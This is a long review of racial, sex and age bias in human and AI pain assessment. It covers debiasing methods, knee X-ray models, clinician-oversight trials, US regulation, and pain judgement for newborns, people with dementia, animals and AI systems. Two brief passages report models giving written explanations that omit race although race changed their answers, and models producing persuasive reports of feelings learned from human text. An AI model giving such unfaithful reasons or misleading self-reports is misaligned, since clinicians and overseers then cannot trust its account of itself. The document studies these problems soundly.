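### Training clinicians

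*Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* (Mulchan, Theriault and colleagues, 2025) tested a 90-minute online session for clinicians who treat young people with sickle cell disease. The session taught 17 clinicians to focus on a patient's personal qualities rather than group membership, and to imagine the visit from the patient's point of view. Another 19 attended an ordinary information session. Three months later, the researchers found no effect of the training on a reaction-time test of racial bias, on agreement with stereotypes about sickle cell patients, or on treatment choices for four animated teenagers in pain.

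The trial had little chance of finding a benefit. Its groups were so small that it could reliably detect only effects of nearly one standard deviation or more. The clinicians also showed no measurable difference in how they treated the Black and White teenagers, so there was no measurable gap for the training to reduce. In discussion groups, the clinicians who took the training still said it had affected them.

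In 2019, Hirsh, who also worked on the sickle cell trial, had reported a clear benefit from a larger trial. He and other colleagues asked 436 residents and fellows to treat virtual patients with chronic pain, then randomly assigned the doctors who showed a bias to training or to a control group. In the training, doctors got feedback on their decisions, talked with virtual patients, and watched videos about how pain affected those patients' lives. A week later, the trained doctors' odds of showing a bias against Black patients were 85% lower than the control group's. The trial did not show whether the effect lasted or carried over to real patients.

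*Evaluation of a novel virtual reality training intervention to address implicit bias* describes training in which White clinicians enter a virtual clinic as a Black woman whose pain the staff doubt. The pilot assessed clinicians' empathy, which may or may not change what they prescribe.

### Hiding race and sex from the model

The simplest correction is to delete the patient's race and sex from the case. The model is then certain to pass a counterfactual test, which compares its answers to versions of a case that differ only in those details, because the versions become identical. The test therefore can't show whether deletion makes the model fairer to real patients, whose notes also differ in other ways.

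Some of those differences reveal race. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examined hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race. A single internal signal in one version of Gemma 2, a small Google model, distinguished Black patients' summaries from White patients' with an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The mentions of race could account for part of that score if most of them were in Black patients' summaries.

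Ahsan and Wallace also cite a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues that gives cleaner evidence. Adam's team removed explicit signs of race from clinical notes and found that programs could still identify the patient's race, though physicians could not. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions.

A diagnosis can also reveal race. Most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, and no one could properly treat a sickle cell crisis without knowing the patient has the disease. Deleting the word "Black" also leaves in words that express doubt, such as "claims", which clinicians use more often about Black patients.

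Deleting the patient's sex has a more obvious medical risk. Sudden lower abdominal pain in a 30-year-old woman could come from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill her. A model may miss this possibility if her sex has been deleted.

One compromise would be to have the model rate pain from a case description that omits race and sex, then give it the full case for diagnosis and treatment. This resembles Wong's proposal to judge urgency separately from the likely diagnosis. However, the compromise would address bias only in the pain rating, and models have shown larger biases in other judgements.

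### Instructions and internal edits

Ahsan and Wallace also compared two ways to make a model disregard the patient's race when the case states it. One was to add the sentence "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" to the prompt.

The researchers' other method was to edit the model's internal calculations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers found seven features related to race in the smaller version of Gemma 2 and nine in the larger, and set them to zero while the model answered.

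They tested both methods on Q-Pain and on three questions about whether a patient's notes suggested a particular condition. To measure bias, they subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which gives the logarithm of the odds of a "Yes". They did this for the Black and White versions of each case, then subtracted the White patient's figure from the Black patient's. A gap of –0.20 therefore means the Black patient's odds of a "Yes" are about 18% lower. If the White patient's chance of a "Yes" were 50%, the Black patient's would be 45%.

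| Question | Model size | Gap at the start | With the instruction | With race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give pain treatment? | Smaller | +0.17 | Reduced | No change |
| Give pain treatment? | Larger | –0.20 | Reduced | No change |
| Risk of cocaine abuse? | Smaller | +0.15 | Overcorrected | No change |
| Risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy? | Smaller | +0.18 | Reduced | Reduced by 0.03 |
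| Risk of fibroids (growths in the womb)? | Larger | +0.51 | Reduced | Reduced by 0.05 |

The instruction reduced the gap in pain treatment in both models, even though the smaller one had favoured Black patients and the larger one White patients. That is a good result for a one-sentence instruction. But it overcorrected the smaller model when asked about cocaine, making it more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients. A hospital could not assume that an instruction that works for decisions about painkillers would also work for judgements about addiction, which often influence who gets painkillers.

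A smaller gap also doesn't show whether the instruction made the model offer treatment to more people or to fewer. Both versions of Gemma 2 are from 2024, and larger models may respond differently.

There is little other evidence on instructions. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies, seven of which tested ways to reduce disparities. Four changed the prompt, and three used algorithms that alter the model or its internal representations. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities, but none set out to correct pain treatment, and most used models that are now obsolete. The reviewers also warn that researchers publish failures less often.

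The internal edit did better on an easier task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of those patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off one race feature lowered it to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, information about race is more widely spread through the model and mixed with medical concepts. Removing all of it might therefore damage the model's medical judgement.

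The features were more useful for finding bias than for removing it. The one most strongly linked to Black patients responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers amplified it, the share of patients whom the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller version and raised it by 9 in the larger. Amplifying features is artificial, so these figures don't show how much the word "Black" in a real note would matter. The models never gave race as a reason in their written explanations, even though the researchers had changed it.

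### Further training on preferred answers

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained models to answer the same way whoever the patient is. Suppose a question asks how to treat the pain of a broken wrist, without mentioning the patient's race or sex. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, answers it. A program then adds a randomly chosen identity to the question, such as "a Hispanic woman", and the model being trained answers the new version twice. One answer might recommend a splint and a strong painkiller, and the other might start with paracetamol and a check for drug misuse. Another program picks the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as the preferred one.

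Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other by minimising the penalty –log σ(a – b – γ). The terms a and b are the model's average log-probabilities per piece of text for the preferred answer and the other answer, each multiplied by the same constant. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as a – b grows, and γ sets the target for that difference.

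The researchers used about 1,500 questions from a collection that doctors and AI systems wrote to provoke biased answers. They trained four open models, two specialised for medicine, and tested them on three tasks, including Q-Pain. For each pain case, they measured the largest difference between any two groups in the model's probability of refusing treatment.

The average of these differences fell for every model. Meditron, one of the medical models, showed significant differences on chronic and acute non-cancer pain under some prompts before training, but none afterwards. The differences also shrank when models decided on referrals and scans, and when they rated statements from the research on bias among nurses.

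The gaps on Q-Pain may have shrunk partly because training made the models less likely to refuse anyone an opioid, and not only because it made them fairer. If refusal rates of 30% and 20% fell to 3% and 2%, the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 1. Far fewer people would go without treatment, but one group would still be refused one and a half times as often as the other.

The method also teaches a model to be consistent rather than to treat pain well. If the teacher model recommended too little pain relief for a patient without a stated race, the trained model would learn to do the same for every group. Poulain and colleagues found that a model could act as its own teacher with only slightly less benefit, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from consistency and not from Gemini's better recommendations.

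To check whether the method made the models less accurate, the researchers gave them 500 questions about biomedical research and found no major loss. These questions don't test whether a model still adjusts painkillers properly to a patient's illness. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which hospitals don't have for most commercial models. Someone must also first remove questions whose answers should depend on the patient's identity, such as those about complications of pregnancy.

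### Training on what patients report

A model's training target is the quantity it learns to predict. If that quantity is a biased human judgement, a more accurate model will reproduce the bias more closely. Emma Pierson and colleagues tested a different target in a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint's cartilage breaks down.

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Their extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or radiologists' grades may miss some of the damage. The standard grading system is decades old and came from research on White British people.

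Pierson's team trained an image model on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 people to predict the pain each patient reported in that knee, rather than the radiologist's grade. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other people.

| Comparison between Black patients and others | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for the X-ray | 10.6 points out of 100 | – |
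| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the model | 6.1 points | 43% |

The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out. A model trained to copy the grades could have matched the radiologists perfectly, and so been judged accurate, while explaining only 9% of the gap. Obermeyer worked on this study and also found that the American algorithm for allocating care had used cost as a measure of need. Both studies show how much can depend on what a model is trained to predict.

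The makeup of the training data mattered as well as the target. When the researchers trained the model without any Black patients, it explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. When they used diverse training sets of the same size, it explained 4.9 times as much.

The model could have shrunk the unexplained gap by recognising race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers found that its scores still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it was not doing only this. Some of the 43% could still have come from recognising race.

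Changing the target could affect treatment. If surgeons considered only knees with both severe pain and severe damage, replacing the radiologists' grade with the model's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%, even with the total number of knees rated as severely damaged held constant. Black patients in the study were less likely than others to have had knee surgery and more likely to be taking opioids, so some may have been taking opioids for damage that surgery could have repaired. But the researchers did not follow any patients whose treatment had changed because of the model.

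The model is a poor substitute for asking individual patients about their pain. Its scores accounted for only 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, Kelli Allen, a specialist in osteoarthritis pain who was not involved in the work, said that self-report will always be the best measure.

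Applying the idea to language models is harder because clinicians write the notes, whereas a machine produces an X-ray. Suppose doctors write "mild discomfort" for pain that White patients rate at 4 and Black patients rate at 6. A model that cannot tell the groups apart would learn to predict a rating between the two, and would underestimate the Black patients' pain. A model that knew the patient's race could learn to correct for the doctors' wording. Hiding race here would preserve the bias, but the more accurate model would fail a counterfactual test.

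### Clinicians as a check on the model

Many hospitals would have a doctor review a model's advice, hoping the doctor will notice when it is biased. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model's advice, they were right 73.0% of the time.

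Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they received advice from a reasonably accurate model, but fell by 11.3 points when the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

Half of the participants also saw an explanation, a coloured map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an old patient's low bone density. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanation, compared with 11.3 without it, and the difference could easily be chance. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

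The trial used image models with a large, deliberately added bias, and it did not involve pain. The biases in language models' pain ratings are much smaller, so each biased rating would do less harm but be even harder to notice. Written explanations may not help either, since models often leave race out of their stated reasons even when it has affected their answers.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest symptoms after a walk. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman performing the same script. The physicians answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then could revise their answers after receiving advice from GPT-4.

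| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Physicians improved by about 18 percentage points whichever patient they saw. An earlier study with the same case had found a bias in physicians' answers, but in this study, physicians did better for the Black woman from the start. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them over video.

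GPT-4's advice improved care for both patients, but the gap between them barely changed, from 16 points to 15. The researchers had checked that the advice did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so the trial tested whether doctors use fair advice equally well for both patients and could not show whether they catch biased advice. It covered only one case, with 25 doctors per patient, and the doctors did not have to judge how much pain the patient was in.

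### Testing the system a hospital will use

When Goh's team repeated some of their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. An update can therefore change a model's advice even if the hospital changes nothing. Copies of the same model can also disagree, as the two copies of Gemma 3 did about opioid doses.

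A hospital would therefore need to test its own version of the model, using its own instructions and style of notes, and repeat the test after each update. It could run a counterfactual test and compare the model's ratings with patients' self-reports, separately for each group. The comparison would also catch underestimation that comes from the notes. Developers have not always tested for bias themselves. Omar, Sorin and colleagues cite a survey of AI decision tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that none included an evaluation of bias.

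American law gives hospitals some reason to check for this bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026). In 2024 the department issued a rule applying this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers software and even paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

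From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use details such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. How this applies is less clear for a language model than for a formula with a box for race, because the patient's race may appear anywhere in a note or the model may infer it from something else.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination, and HHS has said it will not enforce them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*. PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* reports that the other provisions remain in force. It is unclear how actively HHS will enforce them. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope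 of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and removed some of its online guidance.

HHS has also changed its rules under Title VI, a separate law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the department's 2026 rule no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. There will rarely be evidence that anyone intended a model to be biased, so unequal results may be the only sign of a problem. It is not yet clear whether this change will weaken the rule on clinical tools, which is based on a different law.

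HHS is also loosening its certification requirements for health software. Yesil (2026) argues in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that this will lower developers' costs but force hospitals to build their own systems for vetting clinical AI.

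## Judging suffering that cannot be reported or checked

Researchers know that observers underestimate pain because they can compare observers' estimates with patients' own reports. Newborn babies, people with advanced dementia and animals cannot report how much they hurt, so they depend on someone else's judgement. If models learn to judge pain from people who underestimate it, they may repeat the error with these patients, and no self-report will reveal it. This argument is plausible, but each step needs checking because most of the evidence about models comes from written cases about adults who could report their own pain.

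### Equal ratings can both be wrong

Most of the experiments on models test for parity, meaning that a model treats two groups alike. Parity does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose that patients in groups A and B have identical written descriptions, and that a model gives them all the same rating:

| Example | Group A reports | Group B reports | Model rates both | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
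| Both groups underestimated | 8 | 8 | 6 | –2 | –2 |
| Only group A underestimated | 8 | 6 | 7 | –1 | +1 |

The model would pass a counterfactual test in both examples, because changing the patient's group never changes the rating. If the groups are the same size, the average error is also zero when A reports 8 and B reports 6, so checking average accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Researchers would have to compare ratings with self-reports separately for each group to find it.

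In Emma Pierson's study of knee pain, a model that rated pain only from the radiologists' grades would have treated patients with the same grade alike and still underestimated Black patients' pain.

These examples depend on both groups using the pain scale in the same way. A counterfactual test doesn't, because it doesn't use the patients' ratings, but without those ratings it can't detect underestimation.

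### Learning from observers

An observer's rating reflects both the patient's pain and the observer's error. With enough ratings, random errors average out, but an error that most observers share does not. If nurses consistently rate pain of 8 as 6, a model trained on their ratings will learn to predict 6. The nurses' ratings would look the same if the patients' pain really were 6.

Researchers often use clinicians' ratings as the standard even when patients can speak. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* tested how closely three models matched specialists' symptom ratings for 101 cancer patients.

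A model's scores can closely match human raters' scores but be a poor guide to how much patients hurt. In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, four models read short texts by people with chronic pain who were taking opioids long-term, and scored them for catastrophizing, a tendency to dwell on pain and feel helpless about it. The models agreed strongly with human raters, but no model's scores were significantly related to the pain intensity that patients reported, with every correlation below 0.17. Catastrophizing is different from pain intensity, so the models did not fail at their task. But a hospital that used these scores to judge how much pain patients were in would be misled.

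Researchers can detect some of observers' errors without self-report by checking whether ratings rise during a procedure that almost certainly hurts, or fall after a painkiller. These checks can reveal that observers are missing pain altogether, but they are much less useful for detecting smaller errors, such as rating an 8 as a 6.

### A test that hides the patient's number

A model that copies patients' stated pain scores can look accurate but still misjudge patients who haven't given one. In the pilot by Young and Matthews, the stated scores averaged 8.5, and the four models' average ratings were between 8.3 and 8.5. When the researchers replaced the scores with descriptions of behaviour, the averages fell to between 7.1 and 7.7. The lower ratings may not be underestimates, because the patients were invented and the behaviour may have suggested milder pain.

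A better test would use real patients who can report their pain. Each patient would privately rate it from 0 to 10 and then describe it, while a nurse wrote separate notes. Researchers would remove anything that revealed the rating, such as "nine out of ten", and ask the model to estimate it. They would subtract the patient's rating from the estimate and compare the average error between groups. Running the test once on the patients' descriptions and once on the nurses' notes would help show how much of the error came from the notes.

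Suppose the model rated Black patients 1.5 points too low on average and White patients 1 point too low. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, the researchers would need about 250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that half-point gap.

Researchers should also compare patients from different groups who reported the same pain score. A model with little information will tend to guess near the middle of the scale, so it will underestimate the pain of people who report 9 and overestimate the pain of people who report 3. A group with more severe pain would then have a larger average underestimate, even if the model interpreted everyone's words equally well.

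*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) used a similar design outside medicine. A model read sports fans' descriptions of a day at a game and predicted the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given. Two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the actual rating, but the average prediction was about one point too low, mainly because the model underestimated middle and high ratings. A pain model with the same error would underestimate the pain of many of the patients who most needed treatment.

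The veterans project by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the test that pain research needs. The team will compare its model's ratings with the veterans' survey answers and look for underestimation by age, sex, diagnosis and type of clinic, but not by race. The clinical notes can include scores such as "NRS 8/10", so some of the model's apparent accuracy could come from copying them. The analysis also excludes veterans whose notes from the relevant period don't mention pain, so it would miss an extreme case of underestimation, in which a veteran is in severe pain and the doctors wrote nothing about it.

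Even a perfect result would apply only to people who can report their pain. Using the model for other patients would mean assuming that the signs of pain it had learned also apply to them.

### Newborns

Doctors now accept that newborns feel pain, but they have no agreed way to measure it. According to *Assessing Neonatal Pain with NIPS and COMFORT-B*, researchers have created more than 40 scales for pain or sedation in newborns, and none is a gold standard. Observers using these scales typically score signs such as facial expression, crying and heart rate.

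Researchers can validate a pain scale by comparing a painful event with a milder one. Hand, Noble and colleagues (2010), in *COVERS Neonatal Pain Scale*, assessed newborns during a heel prick and a nappy change, and used indicators from three older scales. Researchers can also check whether observers agree. Kanbur, Mutlu and Salihoğlu (2021), in *Validity and reliability of the Neonatal Infant Acute Pain Assessment Scale*, had two observers independently make 1,740 assessments of 145 newborns.

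A higher score during a heel prick suggests that a pain scale responds to pain, but it can't show how much the heel prick hurts. Observers can agree because they share mistaken assumptions, and a new scale can match an old one by repeating its errors. Brain activity provides more independent evidence. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain* cites work by Slater and colleagues that linked newborns' facial expressions to activity in the cortex after a painful stimulus. This makes it more likely that the expressions are related to pain, but it doesn't measure how bad the pain is.

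Llerena, Tran and colleagues (2023) write in *Neonatal pain assessment* that staff often miss newborns' pain and leave it undertreated, but may also mistake stress for pain and treat it inappropriately. They add that babies' responses to pain vary with age. A scale that relies on a vigorous reaction could therefore underestimate the pain of a baby who reacts weakly.

A model trained on such scores could inherit these problems and add its own. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) describes a small image model that detected newborns' pain accurately in one dataset but had difficulty with another.

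### Dementia and impaired consciousness

Observers of people with advanced dementia look for signs of pain such as grimacing, groaning, stiff movement and agitation. *Pain in Alzheimer’s Disease* warns that agitation and restlessness often have other causes. Saravanan, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment*, describe the opposite mistake, in which signs of pain are attributed to dementia. An 84-year-old woman resisted baths and yelled when staff moved her, which they attributed to worsening dementia. A fuller examination pointed to osteoarthritis, and she became calmer after treatment for pain.

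Here too, researchers often compare one observer scale with another. In part of the research for *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6) of the Pain Assessment*, doctors or trained staff assessed patients with an existing scale and then with a newer one. If the observers misread a patient, both scores could be wrong in the same way. *Pain in non-communicative older adults beyond dementia* finds reasonable evidence for several scales in dementia but says their validity in other neurological disorders is still disputed.

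Software already helps to assess such patients. *Pain in people with dementia* analyses 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents with PainChek, an app that US regulators authorised in 2025. The assessment covers 42 signs of pain. AI detects nine in the resident's face, and staff enter the other 33 on a checklist, so the score still depends heavily on what staff notice.

In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) tested a face-reading model built to detect pain in older adults, including those with dementia. Its training data included videos of older people in which trained observers had scored signs of pain. The researchers used an image generator to create portraits of 5,355 imaginary people, about half of them showing pain. They scored the model by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

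| Faces | AUC |
|---|---|
| Young adults | 0.729 |
| Older adults | 0.663 |
| Women | 0.749 |
| Men | 0.670 |

The model therefore did worse on the age group its developers had built it for. However, nobody in these pictures was in pain, and the image generator may have drawn pain less convincingly on older faces. A commercial program that measures facial movements failed to find a face in 29.9% of the images of Black people in pain, compared with 3.6% for White people in pain. If the same happened with real patients, automatic monitoring would often fail for Black patients before it could assess their pain.

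Bias is hard to measure with photographs of real patients, because the patients may differ in how much pain they are in or how they show it. *From Deception to Perception* (2025) proposes using deepfakes to create matched faces. But like a counterfactual test with written cases, this method can show only whether a model treats groups alike.

*Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment in adults* (2024) compares a model with an outside standard, the scores that two physiotherapists had agreed on. The model matched those scores for 60% of images of adults with cerebral palsy. The paper suggests that such systems can make pain assessment less subjective, but a model that matched every score would only be reproducing the physiotherapists' judgement.

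There is even less evidence on language models. Saravanan and colleagues suggest seven uses for these models in dementia care, such as comparing what relatives and staff have noticed, but report no direct evidence yet that any of them works. They want clinicians to make the judgement about pain. They also worry that a fluent summary could make a mistaken reading of a patient's face seem more certain than it is.

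Occasionally a patient recovers and can describe what observers missed. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation at age 26. Staff presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she wrote of having fluid suctioned from her airway: "I tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain."

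Her account proves that observers can be badly wrong, but it can't show how often, because patients who never recover cannot testify and their experiences may differ from hers. In 1994 a task force of medical societies declared that patients in a persistent vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, cannot feel pain. Birch considers this view reasonable but thinks the task force stated it far too confidently. Clinicians are also thought to misdiagnose such conditions in about 40% of cases.

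### Models' attitudes to animals

Research on language models and animals has mostly measured moral attitudes. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), 17 models judged statements that discriminated against animals. On average they recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but mostly did not judge them morally wrong.

A model might score well on such a test just because it knows the vocabulary of animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) discusses questions from the ANIMA benchmark that are meant to prevent this. Each question has two similarly worded answers, one that concludes in favour of animal welfare and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion.

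These attitudes are easy to change. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,700 artificial documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density. After further training on unrelated questions, the animal-welfare copy scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the other 44.8%. The animal-welfare copy did worse at giving practical recommendations, perhaps because it avoided questions in which animals could be harmed.

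A model's sympathy for animals therefore depends partly on which texts its developers choose, and that sympathy may not affect what the model does. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks measured only written answers, not how models act when they have tools.

None of these results shows whether models underestimate animals' pain. A model could rate the suffering of a crab boiled alive as severe and still judge the practice acceptable, or judge it wrong without a good estimate of what the crab feels.

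### Where the analogy with human bias fails

Changing a patient's race in a written case shouldn't change a pain rating, because race alone is almost no evidence of how much a broken leg hurts. But replacing "dog" with "crab" could reasonably change the rating, since the two animals have very different nervous systems and scientists have more evidence of pain in dogs. Unequal ratings could be prejudice or a sensible response to that evidence, and a counterfactual test can't distinguish the two. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with newborns, who show pain differently from adults.

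Researchers studying racial and sex bias also assume that every patient can feel pain, and they test whether observers judge its intensity fairly. With some animals, the first question is whether they feel anything. No member of these species can confirm the answer by reporting what it feels, whereas some adults with early dementia can still describe their pain.

In written cases, models have rated Black and White patients' pain almost equally, and the small differences have tended to favour Black patients. These results don't establish that models will underestimate the pain of patients who can't speak. If models don't predictably reproduce human bias when patients can speak, there is little basis for predicting the size or direction of that bias when they can't.

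The analogy is weakest for AI systems themselves. A doctor who disbelieves a woman's report of pain is rejecting good evidence, since people usually say they are in pain because they are. Birch argues that a language model's statements about its feelings are not good evidence, because the model can learn from its training text how people describe feelings and which descriptions they find convincing. It can therefore produce a believable report whether or not it feels anything.

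Birch calls this the gaming problem. He compares it to robotic patients at Imperial College London, which grimace when trainee doctors press on them. The designers don't mean to deceive anyone, but the grimace isn't evidence of pain because they programmed the robots to imitate people in pain. An animal, unlike a language model, hasn't learned from human writing which behaviour persuades people that it is suffering.

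The hidden self-report test can't solve this problem because it depends on a trustworthy self-report. Birch would instead look inside AI systems for processes that theories of consciousness associate with feeling, though researchers can't yet do this reliably. He considers language models worth investigating but does not think current evidence makes their sentience a realistic possibility. Some critics go further, such as Lori Marino, whose reply to Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, is titled "AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient".

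### Precaution and overtreatment

Birch proposes a way to act without first settling who can suffer. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be detailed enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. In his view, all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects qualify. People whose decisions put such a being at risk of suffering have a duty to consider precautions in proportion to the risk.

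For patients with impaired consciousness, Jonathan Birch thinks clinicians should treat any sign that would indicate pain in a conscious patient as a sign of pain, and give pain relief. British guidelines from 2020 are similar, but allow an exception when there is clear evidence to the contrary. Birch would remove the exception because nobody knows what such evidence would look like. In 80,000 Hours' *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter*, he cites surgery on newborns without anaesthetic as a warning about overconfidence.

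It can make sense to treat pain that probably isn't there. Suppose that a painkiller works, and that leaving real pain untreated is four times as bad as giving the drug to someone who doesn't need it. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of pain is above 20%. If the drug is dangerous enough to make the two mistakes equally bad, the chance must be above 50%.

Birch would ask panels of citizens to judge whether a precaution is acceptable in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. He does not reduce the decision to a formula.

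Needless treatment can do serious harm. Saravanan and colleagues warn that a model could misread delirium, breathlessness, fear, constipation or infection as pain. An opioid could make constipation or breathing problems worse, and calming a patient with an infection could delay the right treatment. A model should therefore give clinicians other possible causes of the patient's distress along with the chance of pain.

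A model should not inflate its pain ratings as a precaution. If it rated every patient who cannot report pain at 9, nurses could not tell whom to see first or whether a treatment had worked. It would be better for the model to give its most accurate estimate, along with its uncertainty, and for clinicians to decide how much caution the patient's situation requires.

Precaution about AI systems has different drawbacks. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that knowingly risks creating artificial suffering. Birch takes the proposal seriously but worries that it could block useful work, including simulations of nervous systems that might replace some animal experiments. He leans towards licensing and enforceable codes of practice, though he admits it is unclear which research they should cover.
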